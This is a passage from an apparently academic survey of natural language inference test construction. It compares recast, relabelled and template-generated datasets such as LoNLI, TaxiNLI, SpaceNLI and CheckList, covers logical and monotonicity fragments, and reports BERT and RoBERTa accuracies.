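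*Recasting*, a method halfway between relabelling and writing templates, turns annotations that people made for another task into labelled NLI pairs. *Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation* (Poliak, Haldar and colleagues, 2018) recasts 13 datasets into about 570,000 pairs, each labelled entailed or not entailed. Some of those datasets mark whether an event in a sentence took place. For these, Poliak and colleagues kept the sentence as the premise, made the hypothesis from the template "The {EVENT} happened", and took the label from the existing annotation. For the premise "I'll need to ponder", the hypothesis is "The pondering happened", which is not entailed.

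Poliak and colleagues hoped that recasting would limit bias because crowd workers don't write the hypotheses, but it did so only in part. In one set, the task is to decide whether a named thing is a person, a place and so on. InferSent, a neural model, scored 92.5% on this set with the premise and 91.5% without it. "Hong Kong" appears 130 times in the set's training data and is a location every time, so the model can label it without the premise. The premise mattered more on the event pairs, where InferSent scored 83.1% with it and 69.1% without.

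Vashishtha, Poliak and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Reasoning in Natural Language Inference*, found the same problem with time. They recast four datasets into five NLI sets with more than a million pairs. One template turns "We waited until 2:25 PM and then left" into the hypothesis "The waiting started before the leaving started." Other templates state that an event lasted longer or shorter than a minute, an hour and so on. On these duration pairs, RoBERTa reached 94.5% with the premise and 91.5% without it. Choosing the most common label for each hypothesis template gave 80.2%. Vashishtha and colleagues suspect that the labels are skewed because about 28% of events in the source data last for minutes. On one of the event-order sets, however, RoBERTa fell from 94.6% to 68.8% without the premise.

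A RoBERTa model trained only on MultiNLI scored within half a point of always guessing the most common label on all five recast sets, although more than a third of MultiNLI's development pairs mention time. Some of that failure may come from the wording, because the rules for making hypotheses can yield phrases like "the being happy started". Recast pairs can therefore be as stilted as templated ones and still have the skewed labels of a corpus.

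Templates have an advantage over relabelled corpora because their author decides how often each word appears with each label. This control only helps if the author uses it, and LoNLI still has too few neutral pairs.

### Changing one word at a time

In LoNLI, the premise that George and Michael are from Germany and Australia respectively entails "George is from Germany" and contradicts "George is from Australia". The two pairs differ only in one slot and the correct label. This control let Tarunesh and colleagues trace uneven results within a single template to the gender of a name or the choice of profession. Relabelled pairs don't allow this, because any two of them differ in length, topic, vocabulary and much else.

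Natural pairs, like written ones, allow small, exact changes. For EQUATE, Ravichander and colleagues took entailed pairs of real news sentences from NewsNLI, with a quantity in both sentences, and altered the quantity in the hypothesis. For instance, changing a crash's death toll from 79 to 80 made the pair a contradiction. On the 218 edited pairs, GPT's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 51.2%, while Q-REAS's rose from 75.4% to 98.1%. GPT had been relying on the words around the numbers.

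The edited labels are correct only if both sentences describe the same crash and "79" means exactly 79, since a crash that killed 80 people also killed 79. A template author can make such conditions explicit. LoNLI, for example, pairs a premise listing somebody's "only children" with a hypothesis containing "exactly 3 children". Numbers are also unusually easy to swap. It would be much harder to edit a news sentence so that only its causal structure changed.

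### The case for natural pairs

The best reason to prefer relabelling, given by Joshi and colleagues, is that it makes a poor score harder to dismiss. Critics of a challenge set can say that the model never saw such sentences in training, or that nobody writes like that. Neither objection applies to TaxiNLI, because its pairs come from MultiNLI, the corpus the models were trained on. A model that does poorly on TaxiNLI's causal pairs is therefore failing on ordinary MultiNLI text.

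Natural pairs can also test several abilities at once. In one NewsNLI pair, the premise is that Emmanuel Miller, 16, and Zachary Watson, 17, are charged as adults, and the hypothesis mentions two teen suspects. The reader has to recognise the numbers as ages, infer that both people are teenagers, and count them. A model could pass separate templates for each of these steps and still fail to combine them. Mixed pairs like this are therefore useful for predicting how a model will perform on news, although they make it hard to diagnose which ability it lacks.

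Then there is everything that a template author doesn't think of. One Adversarial NLI premise describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror film that remakes a 1978 film of the same name. The hypothesis, which a crowd worker wrote in 2019, says that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. This is true if the title can refer to both films, and the model under attack got it wrong. It's hard to imagine anybody planning a template for that. (It also shows a weakness of natural items, since the label was only right for about a year.)

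Template authors also leave out some phenomena they think of. When a phenomenon was hard to put into a template, Tarunesh and colleagues either used an outside resource or dropped it. They say that templates are hard to write for paraphrases and for implicatures that hold only in a particular context. Their causal templates cover only paired actions such as giving and taking. They chose which capabilities to test partly from TaxiNLI, so they had already learned from relabelled data which abilities ordinary NLI pairs call for.

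It makes sense to relabel an existing corpus first, to find out how often an ability matters in that kind of text and how well models handle it there. Templates are better once a researcher suspects a specific failure, for example that a model ignores word order after "respectively", and wants to test for it in isolation.

### The same category names, different results

LoNLI and TaxiNLI share most of their category names, and researchers have tested BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MultiNLI on both, so their results can be compared. Joshi and colleagues ran their models on about 7,800 TaxiNLI pairs. On the full matched development set of MultiNLI, BERT scored 84.7% and RoBERTa 92.3%, against 51.5% for a simple word-counting model. BERT's gains over that model were largest on lexical and syntactic pairs. Joshi and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how each category affected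 whether BERT was right.

*Trusting RoBERTa over BERT* (Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury, 2021) reports accuracy for each capability on an earlier version of the LoNLI test set, built from 194 templates. BERT averaged 59.4% and RoBERTa 68.2%.

| Category | TaxiNLI: effect on BERT | Templates | BERT on templates | RoBERTa on templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | easier | 8 | 96% | 100% |
| Negation | easier | 7 | 67% | 67% |
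| Spatial | easier (not significant) | 8 | 53% | 36% |
| Causal | harder | 6 | 70% | 93% |
| Relational | harder (not significant) | 3 | 71% | 79% |
| Coreference | harder (not significant) | 8 | 59% | 74% |
| Conditional | harder (not significant) | 2 | 52% | 82% |
| World | harder | 5 | 37% | 68% |

With both methods, syntactic pairs are easy and BERT is poor at world knowledge. The results differ most for spatial and causal reasoning. Spatial pairs were among the easier ones in TaxiNLI for both BERT and RoBERTa, yet RoBERTa got only 36% of the spatial templates right. Causal reasoning was harder in TaxiNLI and easier in the templates.

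The same category name can cover very different items in TaxiNLI and LoNLI. In TaxiNLI's example of a spatial pair, a visitor turns right at the end of a lane in the premise and left in the hypothesis, so a model can succeed by noticing one pair of opposites. Some of LoNLI's spatial templates require comparing two distances. Many of TaxiNLI's causal pairs are neutral and have a hypothesis about someone's motive, such as that a man flattered Franklin Roosevelt to gain political favour. LoNLI's causal templates test inferences such as whether Ruth learnt mathematics from Fiona if Fiona taught it to her.

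For negation, the two results may have the same cause. Tarunesh and colleagues found that models tend to predict "contradiction" when the input contains "not", even if the right answer is entailment. This tendency raises accuracy on TaxiNLI's negation pairs, many of which are contradictions, and lowers it on balanced templates.

Numerical reasoning was one of the weakest capabilities on the templates, at 31% for BERT and 53% for RoBERTa. In the first version of their study of Adversarial NLI, Williams, Thrush and Kiela found that the strongest model they tested, a RoBERTa, gave the correct label a higher average probability on numerical pairs (0.52) than on any other broad type. But that model had trained on data from the earlier rounds, which contained many dates and ages.

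These comparisons can't show which method measures an ability correctly, because the items, the label balance and sometimes the training differ all at once. They show that "BERT is good at spatial reasoning" is too broad a conclusion to draw from either test. A researcher could narrow that conclusion by editing TaxiNLI's spatial pairs the way Ravichander and colleagues edited news stories. If BERT labels the left and right pair correctly but doesn't change its answer when both sentences say "right", its correct answer had little to do with spatial reasoning.

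## What a template consists of and how instances are generated

LoNLI and TaxiNLI can give the same model different spatial scores because their spatial items differ. In LoNLI, one person decided what most of those items would be. To interpret a LoNLI score, a reader needs to know how that person turned a category such as "spatial" or "comparative" into thousands of labelled pairs.

One comparative template by Tarunesh and colleagues tests a chain of comparisons:

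- Premise: {NAME1} is {COM ADJ} than {NAME2}. {NAME2} is {COM ADJ} than {NAME3}.
- Hypothesis: {NAME1} is {COM ADJ} than {NAME3}.
- Label: entailment

In one instance, Peter is dumber than Diane and Diane is dumber than George, so Peter is dumber than George. Each slot, marked by braces, is filled from a *lexicon*, the list of words allowed there. Slots can share a lexicon, as the three name slots do here. A *constraint* limits which fillers may appear together. In this template, the same adjective must appear in all three places, and the three names must differ, since otherwise the premise could be that Peter is taller than Diane and Diane is taller than Peter. The *label rule* determines the gold label of each instance. LoNLI uses the simplest rule, which gives every instance of a template the same label.

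A short template can produce a huge number of instances. With 100 names and 20 comparative adjectives, there are 100 choices for the first name, 99 for the second, 98 for the third and 20 for the adjective:

$$100 \times 99 \times 98 \times 20 = 19{,}404{,}000$$

All 19 million strings test the same inference.

### From a capability to 1,000 instances

Tarunesh and colleagues first listed the phenomena that belong to each capability. Under "comparative" they put four: whether two things can be compared, comparative adjectives, superlatives, and combinations of the last two.

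They then wrote several templates for each phenomenon, most of them logical variants of one another. For example, the premise "{NAME1} and {NAME2} are from {CTRY1} and {CTRY2} respectively" can cover three or four people instead of two, and the hypothesis can be about the second person instead of the first or contain "not". Other variants swap the order of the premise's sentences or write a number as a word. CheckList, the tool they built on, comes with lists of common fillers such as names and cities. They added more lists, including one that gives each adjective with its comparative and superlative, so that the program can look up "worse" and "worst" for "bad".

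A program does the rest. In outline:

```
for each template:
    instances = empty set
    while instances has fewer than 1,000 members:
        fillers = a random word from the lexicon of each slot
        if the fillers break one of the template's constraints:
            draw again
        premise    = the template's premise with the fillers inserted
        hypothesis = the template's hypothesis with the same fillers
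        add (premise, hypothesis, the template's label) to instances
```

The generation loop ends only if the template has at least 1,000 different fillings. Most templates do, but some reach that number only by varying people's names. In one LoNLI template, a person faces north, south, east or west and then turns left, right or back. That makes 12 distinct problems, which the 1,000 instances repeat with different names.

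One author wrote all 363 LoNLI templates and the others checked them. This took them close to 40 hours in total, or six to seven minutes per template. *AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual rate as five to seven templates an hour, or nine to twelve minutes each. LoNLI was probably faster because many of its templates are variants, and adding a third person to an existing template takes much less thought than finding a new phenomenon.

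### Constraints that keep the label true

A template can safely have a fixed label only if no permitted filling makes that label wrong. In the "respectively" template, the hypothesis "{NAME1} is from {CTRY2}" has the label "contradiction". The two countries must differ, because if the program drew Germany for both, the premise would entail the hypothesis.

Distances need a similar rule. Tarunesh and colleagues use the same wording, which compares one city's distances to two others, in two templates, one labelled entailment and the other contradiction. The templates differ only in the constraint on the two numbers. For "nearer" to be entailed, the first distance must be strictly smaller than the second, because if they were equal, neither "nearer" nor "farther" would be true.

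The coreference templates need names that indicate gender. From "Ricardo and Angelique are colleagues. He is a minister and she is a model", a reader can infer that Angelique is the model only if the names show who is "he" and who is "she". The program therefore needs separate lists of male and female names. Leslie, a name that works in one of LoNLI's examples about time, would make the answer ambiguous here because it can be a man's or a woman's name.

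Some fillings keep the label correct but add a difficulty that is probably unintended. One LoNLI instance puts San Diego 27 miles from Boston. The label still holds because the premise counts as true, but the model has to disregard real American geography as well as compare two numbers. Invented town names would avoid this.

### SpaceNLI's small world

Words about space are especially sensitive to their fillers. It is normal to talk about the apple near the fridge, but "the fridge near the apple" sounds odd. Abzianidze, Zwarts and Winter (2023), in *SpaceNLI*, found that the size of the objects can even change the label:

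| Premise | Hypothesis | More likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Cindi is opposite to the cat. | Cindi is far from the cat. | neutral |
| The school is opposite to the house. | The school is far from the house. | contradiction |

People judge "far" relative to the size of the things they are talking about. Two buildings that face each other are close, but a person and a cat the same distance apart may not be. A single template that allowed both kinds of filler would give some instances the wrong label.

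To prevent this, Abzianidze and colleagues defined a small world of 171 entities, sorted into 20 subclasses. Some subclasses are general types, such as person, animal and vehicle. Others record whether something can be thrown or entered, or whether it is about the size of a book, a person or a vehicle. Each template (they call it a pattern) has *selection restrictions*, which specify the subclasses that may fill each slot. The program varies only the noun phrases, because varying verbs and prepositions too would have made the world much more complicated. It also checks that each pattern can regenerate the example it came from.

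Those examples started as 56 problems from two earlier works on the semantics of spatial language. Most were entailments, so the team altered them to get other labels. For instance, "John threw the ball into the box" entails that the ball went into the box, but changing "into" to "at" makes the label neutral. After three rounds of revision, with annotators checking the labels, they had 160 patterns and generated 200 instances from each. This method is much slower than LoNLI's, and 171 entities give less variety than open word lists, but far fewer instances are likely to be nonsensical or mislabelled.

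### Labels from judgement and labels from rules

In LoNLI and SpaceNLI, people read a template or an example and decide what follows from it. Richardson and colleagues instead derive the labels of their semantic fragments from formal rules. Their rule for a simple conditional, for example, is:

$$[(p \rightarrow q) \wedge p],\ q \Rightarrow \text{entailment}$$

The program puts a sentence such as "Dave visited Israel" in place of *p* and another in place of *q*.

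For monotonicity, they generate the sentences from a small grammar as well, and the program works out the label word by word:

1. Richardson and colleagues record by hand how quantifiers and negators affect the words around them. "Every" gives the noun after it a downward arrow and the verb an upward arrow.
2. A list orders words from specific to general, as in poodle ≤ dog ≤ mammal ≤ animal.
3. Replacing a word that has an upward arrow with a more general one, or a word that has a downward arrow with a more specific one, produces an entailment. "All dogs danced" entails "all poodles danced".
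4. Replacing words in the opposite direction produces a neutral pair, such as "all dogs danced" and "all mammals danced".
5. Simpler rules produce contradictions, for example by changing "every" in the subject to "no".

Rules can label sentences that a person would struggle to follow, such as those with three relative clauses. Richardson and colleagues see this as an advantage because they think testing some abilities requires items that are hard even for people. Rules also prevent the conflict between LoNLI's two "some" and "all" templates, because a formal system gives "some" only one meaning.

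Formal labels still depend on the assumptions behind the rules. The monotonicity system ranks quantifiers as every ≤ most ≤ some, so "every dog danced" entails "some dog danced". In standard first-order logic, this entailment fails if there are no dogs. Most readers would assume there are dogs, so the ranking is sensible, but it is a human judgement, made once for the whole dataset instead of once per template.

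### CheckList's three types of test

A LoNLI template has a gold label, and the model either matches it or doesn't. Ribeiro and colleagues call a collection of simple labelled examples like this a *minimum functionality test*. It is one of three types of test in CheckList, and the other two don't need a gold label:

- An *invariance test* makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet about an airline, and counts how often the model's prediction changes.
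- A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should affect the answer in a known way, or at least not in the opposite way. After "You are lame" is added to a tweet, a sentiment model shouldn't rate the tweet as more positive.

Ribeiro and colleagues arrange the tests in a grid, with capabilities as rows and test types as columns. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 76.4% of the minimum functionality cases for negation ("I didn't love the food"), 20.8% of the invariance cases with changed locations, and 34.6% of the directional cases with added insults. Invariance and directional tests can use unlabelled text. However, an NLI model that always answered "neutral" would pass every invariance test, whether or not the answer was right.

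To test whether CheckList helps people find errors, Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment model, which the team had already tested extensively. The team thought of about 30 tests, implemented about 20, and found many errors they hadn't known about. Some of the team's tests were new to Ribeiro and colleagues, such as those for hashtags that contain a sentiment ("#IHateYou") and for implicit negation ("I wish it was good").

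The second study was more controlled. Eighteen people with experience in language processing had two hours, including instructions, to test a BERT model that decides whether two questions are duplicates. They worked in three groups of six. "Serious bugs" in the table are those that participants rated at least 3 out of 5 for severity, meaning worth investigating and fixing.

| Group | Tests per person | Cases per test | Serious bugs per person |
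|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| List of capabilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| List, templates and suggested fillers | 13.5 | 198.0 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the list of capabilities. People with templates produced about 40 times as many cases but found, on average, less than one additional serious bug each, a small difference with only six people per group. Ribeiro and colleagues note that people without templates sometimes tested the right concept with too few cases to expose a failure. Even so, the study suggests that deciding what to test matters more than generating many cases.

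### Language models as authors

Language models have gradually taken over more of the work of filling the lexicons. In CheckList, a user can hide a word in a template and get suggestions from RoBERTa. For "I really {mask} the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the user sorts them into positive and negative lists. With newer models, a user can describe the filler in plain words. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) gives the example "{insert pronoun} was a {insert profession}", from which a model writes sentences like "They were a physicist".

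*TestAug* (Yang, Haque and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to write entire test cases from a description of a test and three examples, some of them from LoNLI. A classifier trained on hand-checked outputs then removed invalid cases, such as "Joe isn't at the party" paired with "Joe is at the party" for a test that required entailment. For two other tasks, the program also made new templates by turning familiar words back into slots, but Yang and colleagues did not implement this step for NLI.

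They generated 4,976 new sentences from 150 NLI seed sentences. They estimate that the method saves at least 98% of the manual effort, but they based this figure on template counts (1,441 new ones against 29 originals in sentiment classification) rather than measured time, and it leaves out the work of labelling outputs to train the filter. GPT-3 also struggled with cases that required logic or mathematics, which are a large part of what LoNLI tests. Today's models are far better at both, so this limitation probably no longer applies.

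Xing and colleagues automate more of the process with AutoTestForge, in which a language model writes the template, the word lists and the label, and CheckList fills the slots. Several models then vote on the labels, and the program corrects those that the vote rejects. Xing and colleagues applied this to sentiment and sentence similarity, not to NLI, but the same procedure could produce an NLI set with almost no human work.

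Using language models to check the labels can make a test set easier for language models, and better models may not solve this problem. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, where a tested model should assign the correct sentence a higher probability. They had human judgements for 348 English pairs and 1,693 Quebec French pairs. Three recent language models also judged the pairs, and Tang and Qu then tested ten smaller open models on them.

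Among pairs whose labels people supported, the tested models scored 18.9 points lower on those the main model-based filter rejected than on those it accepted. Removing all the rejected pairs raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of random pairs did not change it. In Quebec French, the filter removed 426 pairs, only 85 of which had labels that the human judges did not support, and it kept 27 pairs with unsupported labels.

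A simpler explanation is that disagreement from any judge, human or model, marks a hard pair. Tang and Qu found that pairs rejected by a single human judge were 13.7 points harder, but the gap was larger for all seven of their main model-based validators. The ranking of the ten models barely changed, so a filtered set could still be used to compare models. The absolute scores could be misleading, though, because the filter removes some items that people get right and models get wrong.

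Tang and Qu studied grammar, so the same gap may not appear in NLI, but the mechanism isn't specific to grammar. If several models share a mistaken reading of "respectively", their vote will replace a correct label with a wrong one and hide the error that the template was meant to find. Using models to suggest fillers and draft templates is less risky, as long as people decide the labels.

### Templates in other languages

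An English template can't be translated word by word, because word order and grammar differ between languages. *Multilingual CheckList* (K, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) instead translates the instances and then reconstructs templates from them. The program fills the English templates, machine-translates the sentences, and looks for places where different words appear between the same neighbouring words. Those differing words become the lexicon of a new slot. The program then looks for a small set of templates that can produce all the translated sentences.

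One English template often becomes several in translation. In Hindi, for example, a verb can change form with tense and gender, so a single sentence frame may not suit every name. Eighteen NLI templates from an earlier version of LoNLI, covering coreference, space, conditionals, comparison and causes, became 54 Hindi templates. When native speakers checked the output, they edited or removed about a third of the templates. Some errors came from the translation. In sentiment templates, the translation of "the service is poor" used a Hindi word for "poor" that means short of money.

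K and colleagues compared this method with three that involve people, using two annotators for each of the three:

| Method (Hindi, NLI) | Minutes per template | Model's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch | 4.69 | 60.3% |
| Translated by hand | 3.67 | 53.4% |
| Extracted, then corrected by people | 1.91 | 45.1% |
| Extracted automatically | 0 | 48.4% |

They conclude that correcting extracted templates is best, and that uncorrected ones are good enough when nobody is available to check them. The similar failure rates in the last two rows only partly support this, since two sets can have the same average and contain different errors. In the table, one model's failure rate also varied by 15 points depending on how people made the templates, so failure rates are comparable across languages only if the templates were made in the same way. People who wrote templates from scratch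 used Indian names, while the other methods kept Western ones.

### Checking a finished set for artifacts

Templates can still accidentally contain clues to the label. In LoNLI, most keywords are balanced between entailment and contradiction, and writing templates in opposing pairs helps keep them balanced. For example, adding "not" to both hypotheses of a "respectively" pair swaps their labels, so "not" appears equally often with each label.

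LoNLI still has too few neutral pairs, so a model that guesses between the other two labels will get nearly half the items right instead of a third. Enough manual work can prevent this imbalance, as in SpaceNLI, where 36.2% of the labels are entailment, 33.1% neutral and 30.6% contradiction. Entailment is also the most common label among SpaceNLI's problems with negation.

A test set with balanced labels can still have clues to the label in the wording of its hypotheses. Under Richardson and colleagues' rules for conditionals, for example, the premise "*p*, and if *p* then *q*" entails *q* and contradicts *not q*, while "*not p*, and if *p* then *q*" is neutral toward both. Suppose the three labels are equally common and the neutral hypotheses are split evenly between *q* and *not q*. A classifier that answers "contradiction" when the hypothesis has a negation and "entailment" when it doesn't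 will be right two thirds of the time without seeing a premise. Using the premise "*p*, and if *p* then *not q*" for half of the entailments and half of the contradictions would remove the clue.

Richardson and colleagues tested for such clues by training simple neural models on one sentence of each pair and on both sentences. In the logic fragments, they used different names of people and places for training and testing, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising names.

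| Model sees | Six logic fragments | Two monotonicity fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always the most common label) | 34.6% | 34.0% |
| Hypothesis only | 49.3% | 56.7% |
| Premise only | 44.3% | 57.4% |
| Both | 52.0% | 59.1% |

They conclude that the fragments are not trivially solvable, which is fair, since the same kind of hypothesis-only model scores 69.0% on SNLI. But the hypothesis-only scores are 15 and 23 points above the most-common-label baseline, so the rules did leave clues in the hypotheses. Some of the clues in the monotonicity fragments probably come from the contradictions, which the program makes by inserting "no" or negating the verb, much as SNLI's crowd workers did. Giving the model both sentences raised its scores by less than three points over hypothesis-only, so it got most of its correct answers without relating the premise to the hypothesis.

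## Templates for negation, "and" and "or", conditionals and quantifiers

Words like "not", "or", "if" and "every" suit templates well, because the label depends on how the sentences are built and hardly at all on the fillers. "Jenny and Sally play with my dog" entails "Jenny plays with my dog", as it would with any other two names. Salvatore, Finger and Hirata (2019), in *A logical-based corpus for cross-lingual evaluation*, call this structural inference. Lexical inference also depends on what the words mean, so "a woman plays with my dog" entails "a person plays with my dog" only because women are people.

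Richardson and colleagues built five of their six logic fragments from Salvatore and colleagues' templates. Salvatore and colleagues first write each pair in a small formal language with people, places and three relations: "has visited", "is taller than" and "is as tall as". A program then turns the formulas into English or Portuguese. In English, the training pairs use men's names and countries, and the test pairs use women's names and American cities. Each set introduces one new operator and may reuse the earlier ones, so if a model passes the "not" set and fails the "every" set, the failure is probably due to "every".

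These original sets have only two labels, contradiction and non-contradiction. Richardson and colleagues rewrote the rules for three labels and added a conditional fragment of their own. Each logic fragment has 3,000 pairs for training, 1,000 for development and 1,000 for testing.

### Negation

The third label causes trouble straight away. In Salvatore and colleagues' negation set, the premise lists visits, such as "Charles has visited Chile, Joe has visited Japan". "Joe didn't visit Japan" contradicts it. But no sentence of the form "X didn't visit Y" can follow from it, because a list of visits that happened doesn't rule out others. Richardson and colleagues solved this with the word "only":

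| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Dave has only visited Israel. | Dave didn't visit Israel. | contradiction |
| Dave has only visited Israel. | Dave didn't visit Russia. | entailment |
| Dave has only visited Israel. | Bill didn't visit Israel. | neutral |

The premise is that Dave went to Israel and nowhere else. The first hypothesis contradicts his going to Israel, the second follows from his going nowhere else, and the third is about somebody the premise doesn't mention. All three hypotheses contain "didn't", so a model can't predict the label from that word.

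Tarunesh and colleagues also trained models on Salvatore and colleagues' pairs, after converting them to three labels. In one of their examples, Lula has visited Valdez and two other women have visited two other towns. They label "Lula didn't visit Yuma" as an entailment, but strictly the pair is neutral, because the premise leaves out "only" and Lula may have visited other towns too.

LoNLI's negation templates put "not", "never" or "hardly" in the premise or the hypothesis. The one that beat every model uses "but not":

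- Premise: {NAME1}, but not {NAME2}, is a {PROFESSION}.
- Hypothesis: {NAME2} is a {PROFESSION}.
- Label: contradiction

This template isolates the *scope* of the negation, the part of the sentence that "not" applies to. In "Janet, but not Stephen, is a dancer", it applies to Stephen but not Janet. The premise contains "Stephen, is a dancer" as consecutive words, so a model with the subsequence shortcut from HANS would answer "entailment". Tarunesh and colleagues attribute the errors to shallow shortcuts of this kind, but these can't be the full explanation, since BERT usually got the template right when the profession was doctor or professor.

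### "And", "or" and "respectively"

The basic template for "and" pairs a premise about two people with a hypothesis about one of them. The fragments make this harder by combining "and" with "only". "Travis, Arthur, Henry and Dan have only visited Georgia" entails "Dan didn't visit Rwanda", and to infer this, a model has to apply "only visited Georgia" to the last name in the list. "And" can also join places. "Dustin only visited Portugal and Spain" entails that he didn't visit Germany but leaves open whether James visited Spain.

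LoNLI's simplest template for "or" has a neutral label:

- Premise: {NAME1} or {NAME2} is {ADJ}.
- Hypothesis: {NAME1} is {ADJ}.
- Label: neutral

"Ann or Barbara is optimistic" is true if Ann is optimistic and also if only Barbara is, so it neither entails nor contradicts "Ann is optimistic". BERT got 1.8% of these examples right and RoBERTa 1.6%. A model that treated "or" as "and" would score this low, though the accuracies don't show which wrong label the models predicted.

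"Respectively" tests whether a model can match two lists in order. Here are four templates with the premise "Mary and David are from Canada and Australia respectively", and the accuracies that Tarunesh and colleagues report for them:

| Hypothesis | Label | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary is from Canada. | entailment | 57.1% | 100% |
| Mary is from Australia. | contradiction | 46.0% | 49.5% |
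| Mary is not from Australia. | entailment | 0% | 0% |
| Mary is not from Canada. | contradiction | 100% | 100% |

The perfect scores in the last row aren't evidence of reasoning, because both models seem to have answered "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contained "not", without comparing the lists. RoBERTa's 100% in the first row is doubtful evidence too, since the model got only half of the second row right.

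### Conditionals

A conditional on its own doesn't settle whether either half is true, so a template has to add a second premise. Logicians distinguish four patterns, shown here for the rule "If Dave visited Israel, then Bill visited Russia":

| Second premise | Conclusion | Name of the pattern | NLI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave visited Israel. | Bill visited Russia. | modus ponens | entailment |
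| Bill didn't visit Russia. | Dave didn't visit Israel. | modus tollens | entailment |
| Dave didn't visit Israel. | Bill didn't visit Russia. | denying the antecedent | neutral |
| Bill visited Russia. | Dave visited Israel. | affirming the consequent | neutral |

Richardson and colleagues' published rules use modus ponens, the same premises with the conclusion negated (a contradiction), and the denied antecedent. The last of these needs some explanation. Write *p* for Dave's visit and *q* for Bill's. The premise is then

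$$(p \rightarrow q) \wedge \neg p$$

If Dave stayed at home, the premise is true whether or not Bill went to Russia. Neither *q* nor ¬*q* therefore follows, and the fragment labels both neutral.

Readers may still disagree with the label. People who hear "if you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars" normally assume that they won't get the money if they don't mow. On that reading "if" means "if and only if", and ¬*q* does follow from a denied antecedent. Template authors who want the logical reading should probably ask for it in the instructions.

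More recent sets drop the neutral label and ask whether an argument is valid. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the four patterns with "if" and also with "all". *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) writes each pattern twice, once with a rule that ends in "then it is" and once with "then it is not". It has 2,680 items for each combination of validity and negation, so a model can't predict validity from a "not" in the rule. With only two labels, "invalid" covers both conclusions that the premises leave open and conclusions that they rule out.

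### Quantifiers

LoNLI's quantifier templates swap "all", "some" and "none" between premise and hypothesis. In one template, "None of the wallpapers are green" contradicts "Some of the wallpapers are green". RoBERTa got every instance of this template right, and BERT got every one wrong. Another template has "some" in the premise and "all" in the hypothesis, and its label is neutral.

A model that took "all" to mean "most" would still pass both of these templates. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) uses a preliminary check on language models that is better designed to catch this error. Its 900 text items and 840 items with images ask whether all or some of a group have a property, such as being orange, and vary whether a majority or a minority of the group has it. The answer to "Are all cubes orange?" should be "no" even if most of them are.

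The fragments combine quantifiers with the difference between people and places. "Everyone has visited every place" contradicts "Timothy didn't visit El Salvador" but is neutral towards "Virgil didn't visit Barry", because Barry is a person. The examples therefore still depend on a little lexical knowledge, which can mislead. Barry is also a town in Wales, and if the sentence meant the town, the label would be contradiction.

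Another set of templates has two quantifiers in the premise, "Someone visited every person":

- "A person visited Mark" is an entailment, since Mark is one of the people visited.
- "Tim didn't visit someone" is neutral, since Tim may or may not be the visitor.

Richardson and colleagues describe this fragment as covering *quantifier scope*, the order in which a reader applies two quantifiers. They take the premise to mean that one particular person visited everybody, but it could also mean that everybody had a visitor, not necessarily the same one. These two labels are correct on both readings, so a model can get them right without choosing between them. Testing scope would require a hypothesis such as "The same person visited Mark and Ruth", which follows on the first reading and is neutral on the second.

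### Monotonicity

In the monotonicity fragments, a word's arrow determines whether a narrower or a broader replacement keeps the sentence true. Logicians call a position with a downward arrow *downward monotone* and one with an upward arrow *upward monotone*. In "All dogs danced", the noun is downward, because a claim about every dog covers every poodle, and the verb is upward, because whoever danced also moved. Swapping one word therefore gives these labels:

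| Swap | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| dogs → poodles (narrower) | All poodles danced. | entailment |
| dogs → mammals (broader) | All mammals danced. | neutral |
| danced → moved (broader) | All dogs moved. | entailment |
| danced → waltzed (narrower) | All dogs waltzed. | neutral |
| all → no | No dogs danced. | contradiction |

"Some" is upward in both positions, so if some poodles waltzed, some dogs danced. "Exactly five" is neither upward nor downward, because we can't infer how many poodles or how many mammals danced from the fact that exactly five dogs did.

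The hard cases come from nesting. In the phrase "dog that chased no cat", "cat" is in a downward position. Putting the phrase after "every" places it inside a second downward position, and the two cancel out, so "cat" can be replaced with a broader word. "Every dog that chased no cat danced" therefore entails "Every dog that chased no animal danced", because a dog that chased no animal also chased no cat.

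The program can also chain several swaps. One of Richardson and colleagues' premises is "All black mammals saw exactly 5 stallions who danced", and the entailed hypothesis is about "a brown or black poodle". The label follows in three steps:

1. "All" is downward for its noun, so "all black mammals" can become "all black poodles".
2. What is true of all black poodles is true of some black poodle, provided there is one.
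3. "A" is upward for its noun, so "a black poodle" can become "a brown or black poodle".

The phrase about the five stallions stays as it was throughout.

Richardson and colleagues made two sets this way, both from a lexicon of about 100 words. The simple set uses five quantifiers and at most one relative clause per sentence, and the hard set uses 14 quantifiers and up to three relative clauses. A program that two of them had already written assigns the arrows. They entered the word properties by hand and used a small grammar, which let them prove that the arrows are correct.

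### What BERT and RoBERTa scored

A BERT model fine-tuned on ordinary NLI data scored 91.0% on SNLI's test set, 62.8% on the monotonicity fragments and 47.3% on the logic fragments. Its score on the logic fragments is slightly below what a simple model got after training on the fragments' hypotheses alone. (A few minutes of further training on the fragments raised BERT's scores to about 98%.)

The first version of LoNLI gives a separate figure for each heading:

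| Capability | Templates | BERT, 2021 | RoBERTa, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 7 | 67% | 67% |
| Boolean | 27 | 64% | 70% |
| Conditional | 2 | 52% | 82% |
| Quantifier | 12 | 45% | 67% |

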